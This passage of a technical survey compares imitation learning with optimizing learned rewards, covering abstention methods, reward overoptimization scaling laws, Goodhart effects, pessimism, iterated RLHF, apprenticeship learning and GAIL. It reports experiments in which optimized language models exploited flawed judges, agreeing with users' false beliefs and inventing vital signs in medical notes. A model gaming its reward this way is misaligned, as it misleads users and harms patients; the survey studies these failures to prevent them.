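| Pendulum | 40% heavier | 99.8% | 2.4% |
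| Crazy Climber | Harder game mode | 98% | 6.2% |
| Freeway | Harder game mode | 89% | 2.4% |
| Space Invaders | Harder game mode | 61% | 3.5% |
| BipedalWalker | Motors at 40% of normal torque | 51% | 1.6% |

These results support Mikulik's concern about networks that share mistakes. For the walking robot, validators that were simply more clones of the demonstrator closed only 16% of the gap, while validators trained to disagree with the chosen policy on the new states closed 51%. In an easier version of Freeway, the demonstrator took the same action in every recorded state, and the clones never stopped.

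Stopping helps only if it happens in time. When the walking robot was shoved once at the start of a run, its later states looked familiar, and SeqRejectron gave no benefit. In one version of Space Invaders, handing over control late was worse than never handing it over. If the environment changes greatly, the algorithm may stop on nearly every run. Stopping is also safe only if someone can take over or the system can safely do nothing.

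SeqRejectron's guarantee is additive, so it does not ensure that a one-in-a-billion event stays rare. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) shows that abstention can provide a multiplicative guarantee when several models are available. The method draws an output from a randomly chosen model. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities the models assign it, divided by the average over all the models. If it accepts nothing after K attempts, it abstains.

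On one attempt, the chance of producing a particular output is the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models assign to it, which cannot exceed the average for the s safest models. Over K attempts, the probability of any harmful outcome is therefore at most K times its average probability under the s safest models, a bound with no logarithm. If that average is 10⁻⁹ and K is 10, the limit is 10⁻⁸. The method does not require knowing which models are safe or which outputs are harmful. With s = 1, it accepts outputs in proportion to the lowest probability that any model assigns to them, much like Cohen and colleagues' imitator.

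The method needs models that often give similar probabilities to the same outputs. This overlap is measured by averaging the s lowest probabilities for each output, then adding up the averages over all outputs. If the overlap is 0.5, all ten of ten attempts fail 0.1% of the time, but if it is 0.01, they all fail 90% of the time. Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little. Their bound on risk also applies to each answer separately, so the risk can add up over many answers.

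## Why optimizing a learned reward has no comparable guarantee

When developers train a system to maximize a score instead of copying a demonstrator, they often have to learn the score first. The procedure then has two stages:

1. Fit a learned reward to data, such as demonstrations, ratings, or people's choices between pairs of answers.
2. Search for the policy with the highest learned reward.

The most common way to optimize a learned reward is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as language-model developers call it. A learned reward can be very accurate on average and still produce a policy far worse than the demonstrator, because optimization may lead the policy to the few situations where the learned reward is much too high.

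### Reward error where the policy goes

Let Ĝ(τ) be the learned reward for a trajectory, Ĵ(π) its expected value under policy π, and π̃ the candidate policy with the highest Ĵ. If π* is the candidate with the highest true reward, then

J(π*) − J(π̃) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̃)] + [Ĵ(π̃) − J(π̃)]

The middle bracket is zero or negative, because no candidate scores higher than π̃ under the learned reward. Dropping it leaves

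J(π*) − J(π̃) ≤ E_{π*}|G − Ĝ| + E_{π̃}|G − Ĝ|

The loss is at most the reward error on the best policy's runs plus the reward error on the chosen policy's runs. The same steps work for any other candidate in place of π*, including the demonstrator:

J(π_E) − J(π̃) ≤ E_{π_E}|G − Ĝ| + E_{π̃}|G − Ĝ|

If the training data are the demonstrator's runs, a good fit makes the error small under π_E but not necessarily under π̃. Optimization produces π̃ only after the learned reward is final, and it favors policies whose learned reward exceeds their true reward.

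A coverage ratio connects the two errors. If μ is the distribution of the training data, let

C(π) = max_τ P_π(τ)/μ(τ)

No trajectory is more than C(π) times as common under π as in the data, so the average error under π is at most C(π) times the average error on the data. Write ε_r for the average reward error on the demonstrator's runs. With data from the demonstrator,

J(π_E) − J(π̃) ≤ [1 + C(π̃)] · ε_r

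The ratio is infinite if π̃ ever does something that the demonstrator never does.

### One harmful action in a thousand choices

Suppose a demonstrator takes a harmful action in 0.1% of its choices. The action does 100 points of harm and all other actions do none, so the demonstrator's expected harm is 0.1 points per choice. An imitator within a total variation distance of 0.002 takes the harmful action at most 0.3% of the time, so its expected harm is at most 0.3 points per choice.

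Suppose a learned reward gives every harmless action its correct value of 0 but gives the harmful action +1 instead of −100. An optimizer takes the harmful action every time, so the expected harm is 100. Yet the learned reward is wrong on only 0.1% of the demonstrator's choices, and its average error on them is 0.001 × 101 = 0.101. The optimizer takes the harmful action 1,000 times as often as the demonstrator, so C is 1,000, and the average error on the optimizer's choices is 1,000 × 0.101 = 101.

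Making the action a thousand times rarer doesn't help the optimizer:

| | Once in 1,000 choices | Once in a million choices |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator's expected harm | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| Limit on the imitator's expected harm | 0.3 | 0.0003 |
| Average error of the learned reward | 0.101 | 0.000101 |
| Coverage ratio | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Optimizer's expected harm | 100 | 100 |

The limit in the imitator's row is correct only if the imitator's distance from the demonstrator shrinks in proportion, from 0.002 to 0.000002. If the distance stayed at 0.002, the limit would fall only to about 0.2.

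The mistake is also harder to find when the action is rarer. A random sample of 1,000 demonstrator choices misses the one-in-a-thousand action 37% of the time and the one-in-a-million action 99.9% of the time.

### The exact claim

Because rewards are bounded, no policy in the example can do more than 100 points of harm per choice, but the same limit applies to an untrained policy. Optimizing a learned reward has no limit on loss that starts from the demonstrator's performance and tightens as the average training error falls. However small ε_r is, some learned reward with that average error leads an optimizer to lose the full range of the reward, because the error can fall on a rare enough action.

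Errors in a learned reward don't always reduce performance. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a learned reward that equals the true reward plus a constant. Such a reward can be off by 50 points everywhere and still rank all answers correctly, so optimizing it is harmless.

A guarantee is also available if the learned reward is within δ of the true one on every possible trajectory, including those that nobody has recorded, since the loss is then at most 2δ. This bound is useful only if δ is small compared with the reward that a policy can earn. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a task with a large reward M at a final goal, after which the agent has to spend a very long time in an ordinary state. If the learned reward also gives M/20 per step at an intermediate goal, the policy that maximizes the learned reward stays there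 forever. The error of M/20 is small relative to M but larger than the average reward per step from pursuing the final goal.

### Why cloning keeps its bound

Behavior cloning also trains on one set of states and acts in another. Its bound still holds because we can measure how often the imitator makes a first mistake from the demonstrator's runs, and the bound assumes the worst possible performance after that mistake.

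Nothing comparable limits how often an error in a learned reward matters. If a cloned driving program makes mistakes only in fog, it makes them no more often than the demonstrator drove in fog. But if a learned reward is too high only for foggy trips, a policy optimized for it that can choose its departure time may wait for fog every day.

### A reward that leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a machine whose reward covers only some of the attributes of the world that a person cares about. In the paper's model, a limited resource forces trade-offs among all of these attributes. If the machine settles in a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there, because otherwise the machine could lower one slightly and use the freed resource to raise its score.

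"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a website that recommends content. The designers care about the sum of ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. Suppose the reward covers only revenue and engagement, no value can fall below zero, and the site starts with high diversity and well-being.

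| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Machine's score | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the trade is worthwhile, because the site has too little revenue and engagement. Later the trade loses more than it gains, and the site ends up worse off than when it started.

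The floor at zero keeps the damage small here. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if an omitted attribute can fall far enough, the person's true utility eventually drops below any given level. Their main condition is that moving the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, which tends to be true when each attribute has diminishing returns. This does not contradict the cap from bounded rewards, because their theorem allows true utility to fall without limit.

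One remedy in the model is to make the machine leave the omitted attributes unchanged, so that every gain in its score is a real gain. However, the designers then have to protect attributes they may not have thought of.

### Goodhart's law in decision processes

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain it geometrically for Markov decision processes with finitely many states and actions. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are the discounted frequencies with which the policy visits each state-action pair. The possible points form a polytope, a shape with flat sides. Expected reward is linear in these coordinates, so for each reward function it rises fastest in one direction. The angle between the directions for the learned and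 true rewards measures how much the two rewards disagree.

Suppose someone wants to get as far north as possible in a large room but follows a compass that points 60° east of north. At first, each meter walked takes them half a meter north. Then they reach the north wall, which runs 10° south of due east. Following the wall eastward still counts as progress by the compass, but each meter now takes them 0.17 meters south. Optimizing a learned reward can similarly lower the true reward when it reaches a side of the polytope and continues along it.

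Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small simulated environments with randomly generated rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments.

They also derived a stopping rule for a developer who knows that the angle is at most θ. Training stops when the learned reward gained per unit of distance falls below sin θ times its steepest possible rate. For the walker, sin 60° is 0.87 and the rate along the wall is cos 40°, or 0.77, so the walker stops at the wall. The rule prevented the decline in every experiment but lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. If the true angle exceeds θ, the rule may be no better than unlimited optimization.

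A small average error on the demonstrator's data doesn't imply a small angle between the learned and true rewards. In the example with the harmful action, they point in exactly opposite directions, even when the average error is 0.000101.

### Rewards inferred from behavior

A learner that infers a reward from demonstrations also needs a model of how people act on their goals. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that the learner cannot infer this model from behavior alone. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) study how much a slightly wrong model affects the inferred reward.

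In the worst case, a small error in the assumed model of the demonstrator can cause a large error in the inferred reward. For any task with continuous actions, any assumed model and any data set, Hong and colleagues construct a demonstrator whose behavior is arbitrarily close to the model in every state, as measured by KL divergence. Although the data contain the demonstrator's most likely actions, the squared error in the inferred reward parameters is more than half the largest possible value. They consider this construction unlikely in practice because it changes the demonstrator's behavior only at the exact actions in the data.

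They also prove a bound on the error in the reward parameters under an assumption called strong log-concavity. Roughly, this means that once raising a reward parameter has made an action less attractive, raising it further never makes the action more attractive again. The expected squared error in the parameters is then at most 2/c times the KL divergence between the demonstrator and the model, averaged over the demonstrator's states, where c is larger when behavior depends more sharply on the parameters. In their experiments, which included data from people playing a lunar landing game, small errors in the model did not cause large errors in the reward.

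This positive result bounds the error in the reward but not the loss from optimizing it. Hong and colleagues point out that some environments amplify small differences between rewards, so the loss can't be bounded without knowing where the reward will be used. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Duan and colleagues found that learned rewards can fail when researchers reuse them to train a new policy from scratch. A plausible cause is that the new policy tries behavior the original data didn't cover.

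### Overoptimization in language models

Overoptimization is training that keeps raising the learned reward while the true reward falls. Measuring it with human judges is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its labels for pairs of answers, then optimized language models against the smaller reward models.

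They tried reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized and the original model, the change in the gold reward closely followed these formulas:

Best-of-n: d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. With best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models and more data gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance.

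*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the pattern is consistent across training methods and model sizes.

Gao and colleagues found no clear law for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the true rewards of different answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K from the original model, no method can gain more than

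σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit on data arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the learner has no reason to expect any other answer to be better than average. Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), further optimization cannot raise this ceiling. Data raise it very slowly. For p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases it by only 37%.

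In experiments by Aouad and colleagues, a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters labeled up to 300,000 comparisons. A curve based on √log M explained about 95% to 99% of the variation in the highest gold reward that optimization reached. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on log M fit about equally well, so the exact formula is uncertain. Curves based on M or √M fit much worse. The researchers have not yet tested the law with human preferences. The law describes the best achievable gain, not the loss from optimizing too far.

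### What good coverage requires

These failures depend on errors where data are scarce, so better coverage might restore a guarantee. Let C* be the largest ratio of the best policy's visit frequency to the data's, for any state-action pair at a given step. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that if C* is finite, on the order of |S|H²C*/x² samples are enough to come within x points of the best policy. If C* is infinite, no algorithm can guarantee an improvement on the policy that produced the data.

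A small example shows why the number of samples has to grow with the coverage ratio. Suppose a common action is worth half a point and a rare action, which has probability p in the data, is worth either one point or nothing. If the rare action is missing from the data, the learner has no evidence of its value, and any strategy loses at least a quarter of a point on average in one of the two cases. With 1/p samples, the action is still missing about 37% of the time. Matching the best policy therefore takes on the order of 1/p samples, and 1/p is the coverage ratio when the rare action is best.

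*Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) bounds the error in the learned reward and uses coverage to turn this into a bound on lost reward. It compares fitting ratings directly with fitting the differences between ratings of answers to the same prompt. Fitting differences removes any error shared by all answers to a prompt, which could not affect the choice among them anyway. Rating more answers per prompt reduces the effect of noise, but can't fully replace rating answers to more prompts.

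Good coverage is hard to get for language models because they can write far more answers than anyone can label. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) notes that practical training often fails to meet a strict coverage assumption. Developers can keep the ratio down by penalizing departures from the demonstrator, although this may fail if reward errors have heavy tails. They can also learn the reward by comparing the policy with the demonstrator throughout training.

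### Pessimism

A pessimistic learner optimizes a low estimate of the reward instead of its best guess. Suppose G_low(τ) is never higher than the true reward G(τ) for any trajectory. The chosen policy then cannot score higher than it deserves, so its own error drops out of the derivation:

J(π_E) − J(π̃) ≤ E_{π_E}[G − G_low]

This guarantee is relative to the demonstrator and involves no coverage ratio. The loss is at most the average margin of caution on the demonstrator's own runs. In the example, suppose the low estimate is −2 for the harmless actions and −150 for the harmful one. The optimizer then chooses a harmless action, and its loss is at most 0.999 × 2 + 0.001 × 50, or about 2 points.

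It is difficult to find an estimate that is low enough everywhere, including for actions with few or no labels. Theorists usually assume that the true reward belongs to a known set of candidates. If every plausible candidate overrates the same harmful action, pessimism doesn't help.

Too much caution can also prevent improvement. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares two ways of preparing for the worst plausible reward. The guarantee for maximizing worst-case reward depends on how well the data cover the policies themselves, while minimizing worst-case regret requires good coverage only of the differences between the chosen policy and others that could plausibly be best.

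### Repeated relabeling

Developers can also collect new labels on the current policy's output, refit the reward and optimize again. Like DAgger, this gathers data on the states the policy visits.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that regular updates to the reward can guarantee steady improvement in their model. The guarantee requires that the machine does not waste resources and that it changes the world slowly compared with how often people update the reward. If it might waste resources, the best worst-case strategy is to switch it off immediately.

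For online RLHF, *$f$-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) proves that total regret grows logarithmically with the number of rounds if the learner favors uncertain answers and the true reward is among the candidate rewards. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) gives conditions under which total regret never exceeds a fixed limit. Such a limit can still allow severe harm in the early rounds, before the labels reveal the learner's mistake.

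Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi measured the effect of four rounds of relabeling by a gold reward model in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025). In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200, but by the fourth it stayed positive even at high divergences. The most reliable approach was to train each reward model on all the labels so far and restart the policy from the original language model. When training continued from the previous policy, overoptimization was hard to reverse. Gains leveled off after about three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four.

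The type of feedback matters too. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), new labels corrected a reward model that predicted only numerical scores, but in every round the policy overoptimized it again within 200 training steps. A reward model that also learned from an expert model's written feedback was much more robust to overoptimization.

### Labeling what an optimizer would choose

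Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, look for the best answers to label before optimization starts. A cheap judge scores a language model's answers, and a limited number of accurate labels are available to correct it. For an objective that includes a penalty on KL divergence, they prove

regret ≤ (b/2) · C · Var(G − Ĝ)

Here b is the strength of optimization, and the variance measures the remaining reward error on the distribution that supplies the labels, ignoring any constant offset. C is the largest ratio of an answer's probability under a relevant optimized policy to its probability in that distribution. Relevant policies include those optimized for the true reward, the corrected reward, and mixtures of the two.

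Envelope sampling keeps C as small as possible in the worst case. For every answer, it finds the highest probability that optimization could give that answer under any plausible reward. It then draws answers for labeling in proportion to these probabilities. Answers that are rare in the original model but could become common after optimization therefore get labels.

Dandapanthula and colleagues analyze a case much like the example with the harmful action. The judge overrates m harmful answers, which together have a small probability q under the original model, and each label corrects only the answer it belongs to. Envelope sampling needs on the order of m log m labels, the best rate any fixed sampling distribution can achieve, while sampling from the original model needs on the order of (m/q) log m. With 100 harmful answers and q = 0.001, about 1,900 labels from envelope sampling are enough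 with 99% confidence, while about 50,000 labels from the original model are not enough under strong optimization.

In one experiment, a judge rewarded a language model for agreeing with users who held false beliefs. The model initially answered 3.1% of questions incorrectly, and optimizing against the judge raised this to 37.7%. The error rate was still above 33% with corrections based on 256 samples from the original model, but was 2.1% with corrections based on 256 samples from the envelope.

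The other experiment involved summaries of doctor-patient conversations. The judge rewarded complete notes but did not detect invented vital signs. After corrections based on eight notes from the original model, optimization increased the share of notes with at least three invented vital signs from 1.6% to 19.8%. When the corrections were based on eight notes from the envelope instead, the share was 1.0%. Another language model, not a physician, supplied the accurate labels.

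The guarantee assumes that the true reward lies within a known distance of the judge's scores, which developers usually cannot verify. If the scores are further from the true reward than developers think, an optimizer may more often select answers that the envelope seldom includes.

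## Learning a reward by comparison with the demonstrator

Optimizing a learned reward can still guarantee performance relative to the demonstrator if the learner keeps revising the reward. The two-stage procedure finishes learning the reward before optimization begins. Apprenticeship learning and adversarial imitation instead alternate between looking for the reward under which the current policy falls furthest behind the demonstrator and training the policy to close that gap.

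### The core inequality

Let 𝓕 be a class of candidate reward functions f(s, a), and write J_f(π) for the expected total of f under policy π. Suppose that no function in the class favors the demonstrator by more than ε per step:

max_{f∈𝓕} [J_f(π_E) − J_f(π̂)] ≤ εH

If the true reward belongs to 𝓕, it is one of the functions in this maximum, so

J(π_E) − J(π̂) ≤ εH

The proof uses no other assumptions, so the learner doesn't have to know which function is the true reward, and the rewards it used during training can all be wrong. If the true reward lies outside the class but within b of some member at every state and action, the limit becomes (ε + 2b)H, because substituting that member changes each policy's total reward by at most bH.

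If 𝓕 contains every function with values between 0 and 1, ε is the total variation distance between the frequencies with which the two policies visit state-action pairs. A smaller class makes the gap easier to estimate and close, but the bound then holds for fewer possible reward functions.

In the earlier example, the demonstrator takes a harmful action once in 1,000 choices. Suppose 𝓕 contains every reward that gives this action a value from −100 to +100 and all other actions zero.

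| Round | Value of the harmful action in training | How often the policy takes it | Largest gap per choice | Value that exposes the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 100% | 99.9 | −100 |
| 2 | −100 | 0% | 0.1 | +100 |

The two-stage procedure ends with the policy from round 1. In the comparison method, comparing that policy with the demonstrator exposes the problem, and the policy from round 2 avoids the harmful action. A learner that tolerates a gap of 0.1 can stop after round 2. To close the gap completely, it can use the first policy for one choice in 1,000 and the second for the rest. This mixture matches the demonstrator under every reward in the class.

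Repeating the comparison on the policy's own behavior protects against errors in the reward. If the policy exploits an error, its behavior moves away from the demonstrator's, and the next comparison can reveal the difference. The rewards themselves remain unreliable. A developer who optimized a policy for the last reward in the table, +100, without further comparison would get a policy that always does harm.

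The imitation method SQIL gives the demonstrator's recorded state-action pairs a reward of 1 and the imitator's own pairs a reward of 0, and never updates these rewards. *Of Moments and Matching* points out that SQIL therefore has no guarantee on the quality of its policy. In simulated control tasks, SQIL's performance collapsed, while that of AdRIL, a related method that updates the reward, did not.

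### Apprenticeship learning

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of k known features, such as driving in the right lane or touching another car. Each feature lies between 0 and 1, and the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. Let μ(π) be the list of expected feature totals under policy π, discounted by γ per step. Then J(π) = w · μ(π) for the true weights w, and two policies with the same feature totals earn the same reward whatever the weights are. The algorithm works as follows:

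1. Estimate the demonstrator's feature totals from the recordings and start with any policy.
2. Find the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the largest margin.
3. Stop if this margin, measured over a whole run, is at most ε.
4. Otherwise, find the best policy for those weights, compute its feature totals and return to step 2.

Each new policy is optimal for the weights that exposed the gap, so it does at least as well as the demonstrator under those weights, and they can't expose the gap again. Abbeel and Ng prove that the loop ends after a number of rounds roughly proportional to k.

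At that point, at least one of the policies is no more than ε worse than the demonstrator under the true weights, but the learner can't determine which one. A person can test the policies and choose one, or the learner can draw one at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that bring the average feature totals as close as possible to the demonstrator's.

The theorem's guarantee requires many demonstrations. With 15 features and γ = 0.99, where the maximum total reward is 100 points, guaranteeing a loss of at most 10 points with 95% confidence takes about 19,000 runs. In a driving simulator, however, two minutes of demonstration were enough to reproduce each of five driving styles. For a demonstrator who hit as many cars as possible, the collision feature averaged 0.117, and for its imitator 0.133. The averages for a careful driver and its imitator were 0 and 0.0001. Abbeel and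 Ng picked the final policies by inspection and had no true reward to score them with, so this experiment tests how closely the imitators resembled the demonstrators, not the size of the bound.

### Surpassing the demonstrator

Matching the feature totals also prevents the imitator from doing much better than the demonstrator. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007), remove this ceiling by treating the problem as a game. The learner chooses a policy, or a random mix of policies, and an opponent chooses the weights, which cannot be negative and must add up to 1. The value of the game is

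v* = max_π min_w [w · μ(π) − w · μ_E]

The opponent does best by putting all the weight on the feature where the policy compares worst with the demonstrator. So v* is the largest improvement that the learner can achieve on every feature at once, and the guarantee is

J(π̂) ≥ J(π_E) + v* − ε

The value is never negative, because for any fixed weights the best policy does at least as well as the demonstrator, and by von Neumann's minimax theorem the value is the same whichever player chooses first. The algorithm repeatedly finds the best policy for the current weights, then shifts weight toward the features on which that policy does worst relative to the demonstrator. The number of rounds grows only with log k.

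This approach assumes that more of each feature is good. A designer who is unsure whether a feature is good can include both the feature and its negative. Any gain on one is then an equal loss on the other, so v* is zero and the learner goes back to matching the demonstrator.

Syed and Schapire tested the method in a driving simulator with three features, which rewarded driving fast, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One demonstrator drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road.

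| | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road events per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad demonstrator | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Abbeel and Ng's method | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Game method | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| Game method without a demonstrator | Medium | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows are identical, which suggests that the improvement came mainly from the features rather than the demonstrations. Another demonstrator drove at top speed and ignored collisions. The game method matched that speed and cut collisions from 1.1 to 0.5 per second. The theorem did not guarantee this improvement, because no policy can exceed top speed and v* was therefore zero.

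A program could beat a demonstrator on all three features and still run over pedestrians, because none of the features depends on them. This omission makes b large in the core inequality, and closing the measured gap does not reduce b.

### Adversarial imitation

A neural network can replace the hand-picked features. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, introduced a method known as GAIL, in which a network called the discriminator estimates the probability D(s, a) that a state-action pair came from the imitator rather than the demonstrator. Training repeats three steps:

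1. The imitator makes several runs in the environment.
2. The discriminator learns to distinguish the pairs in these runs from the recorded ones.
3. The imitator takes a small reinforcement learning step, with −log D(s, a) as the reward.

If a pair is three times as common in the imitator's runs as in the demonstrator's, an ideal discriminator gives D = 0.75, and the reward is 0.29. If it is a third as common, D is 0.25 and the reward is 1.39. The reward for an action therefore falls as the imitator overuses it. With an ideal discriminator, the imitator minimizes the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two policies' visit frequencies, a measure based on the KL divergence of each from their average.

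Ho and Ermon compared GAIL with behavior cloning and with two methods whose rewards were weighted sums of features. On a simulated four-legged robot, both feature-based methods did worse than random actions. On a simulated humanoid, cloning never got above 60% of the demonstrator's performance, while GAIL matched the demonstrator at every dataset size tested. On a simple reaching task, however, cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL.

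GAIL's main drawback is the amount of practice it requires. It needed about as much interaction with the environment as reinforcement learning had needed to train the demonstrator from the true reward. A driving program would drive badly at first, so it would have to practice in a simulator. Ho and Ermon suggest shortening the practice by starting from a policy trained by behavioral cloning.

### Three kinds of matching

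*Of Moments and Matching* puts these methods in the same framework as cloning and DAgger. A moment is the average of some function over a policy's behavior, and each method trains the imitator to match the demonstrator's moments. In the table, ε is the largest remaining gap in moments per step after scaling the functions to a common size, u is recoverability, and the limits omit constant factors.

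| What the learner matches | Limit on the loss | Access required | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward at each step, on the imitator's own runs | εH | Environment | Apprenticeship learning, GAIL |
| Future reward if the imitator continues, on the demonstrator's runs | εH² | Recordings only | Behavior cloning |
| Future reward if the demonstrator continues, on the imitator's runs | εuH | Environment and queries to the demonstrator | DAgger, AggreVaTe |

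The last two limits have the same form as the earlier ones for cloning and DAgger. The limits in the three rows are hard to compare because ε measures something different in each. For the imitator with a 10% chance of driving into a ditch at the first of 100 steps, ε is 0.001 on the demonstrator's runs and 0.1 on its own, so εH² with the first value and εH with the second both come to 10 points. Comparing the imitator's own runs with the demonstrator's doesn't improve a given policy, but the gap includes all the damage from the mistake, so a learner that reduces the gap to 0.001 loses at most 0.1 points.

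Getting the gap that low can be very hard. *Of Moments and Matching* illustrates this with a tree-shaped task, in which every action leads to a different new state. With two actions and 100 steps, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible runs, and matching rewards may require searching all of them because each action affects every later state. If the learner instead matches future rewards on a fixed set of states, it chooses between two actions at each of 100 steps.

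The choice of functions can also help the learner ignore harmless differences from the demonstrator. In a simulated flight through a forest, the demonstrator avoided trees by passing them on either side. DAgger learned the average of left and right and flew straight into a tree. An alternative that penalized the learner only for failing to swerve left or right got through the forest.

### Discounted tasks and faster rates

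*Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* finds the same difference between cloning and GAIL in discounted tasks, where 1/(1−γ) takes the place of the horizon. If cloning achieves an average KL divergence of ε between the two policies' actions on the demonstrator's states, its loss is at most

2√2 · R_max · √ε/(1−γ)²

If GAIL achieves a Jensen–Shannon divergence of ε between its visit frequencies and the demonstrator's, its loss is at most of order √ε/(1−γ). At γ = 0.99, the factor that depends on γ is 100 for GAIL and 10,000 for cloning. The paper does not conclude that GAIL is better overall, and ε again measures a different quantity in each bound. In experiments with three demonstrations, cloning fell behind GAIL as γ increased, but it was competitive with many demonstrations.

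These bounds for GAIL assume an ideal discriminator, but a real one can represent only some functions. If it can represent only constants, the measured gap between any two policies is zero. A discriminator that can represent more functions detects more real differences, but with few demonstrations it also responds to accidental ones. In the experiments, a moderate penalty on how sharply the discriminator's output could change worked better than no penalty or a strong one.

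*Provable Benefits of Regularization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds two penalties to the game, one on large rewards and one on the policy's KL divergence from a reference policy. With N demonstrations and K practice runs, the remaining gap is of order 1/N + 1/K, ignoring logarithmic factors, even if the demonstrator acts partly at random. Reducing the gap to a tenth takes about ten times as much data, compared with about 100 times as much under earlier guarantees for similarly general settings.

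However, this gap is defined for the game with penalties and differs from the regret to the demonstrator. The penalties can make the policy deviate from the demonstrator's, so some regret may remain even when the gap is zero. The result therefore does not contradict the slower rate that Foster and colleagues proved unavoidable for demonstrators who act at random.

### Bounds when many rewards remain plausible

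A developer may also want to check a finished policy when the demonstrations are consistent with many different rewards. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a bound for this purpose, and they tested and extended it in *Toward Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Robot Learning from Demonstration* (2017). The method has three steps:

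1. Draw many reward functions at random, favoring those that explain the demonstrations well.
2. For each one, compute how far the policy falls short of the best policy for that reward.
3. Sort these losses and report a high percentile, with a margin for sampling error.

With 495 independent samples, for example, the 478th smallest loss is an upper bound on the 95th percentile of the loss with 95% confidence. The method measures loss relative to the best possible policy. Since the demonstrator can't do better than that policy, the bound also holds for regret relative to the demonstrator.

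The alternative is a worst-case bound equal to the largest difference between the policy and the demonstrator in any one feature total. It allows for extreme rewards that the demonstrations make very unlikely. In 200 randomly generated grid worlds, Brown and Niekum found that their bound was much closer to the true loss than this one and still rarely fell below it.

The bound can also guide training. In one example, a single demonstration showed that red squares were worse than white ones but not by how much. The policy for the most likely reward crossed some red squares, while a policy chosen to minimize the bound avoided them all. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses the bound to decide what to ask the demonstrator next.

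Brown and Niekum's method must solve the whole task again for every sampled reward, which they consider one of its main drawbacks. It also needs a model of how reliably the demonstrator pursues the reward. When 20% of the demonstrator's actions were random but the model was set for nearly perfect choices, the bound was often too low. Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that one cannot tell from the demonstrations alone which model is right.

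## Limiting how far optimization moves from the demonstrator

A developer can optimize a learned reward and still keep a guarantee relative to the demonstrator by limiting how much more likely any behavior may become. The starting point is a base policy π₀, usually a model that imitates people. Suppose that the optimized policy π never makes a trajectory more than M times as likely as the base policy does:

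P_π(τ) ≤ M · P₀(τ) for every τ

Adding up over trajectories gives the same limit for the probability of any event. If c(τ) ≥ 0 is the harm done in a run, it also gives

E_π[c] ≤ M · E_π₀[c]

The learned reward does not appear in this inequality, so the limit holds however wrong that reward is. In the example from the previous sections, the demonstrator takes, in 0.1% of its choices, an action that does 100 points of harm, and an unrestricted optimizer takes it every time. If the base policy copies the demonstrator perfectly and M is 16, the optimizer takes the harmful action at most 1.6% of the time, and its expected harm is at most 1.6 points.

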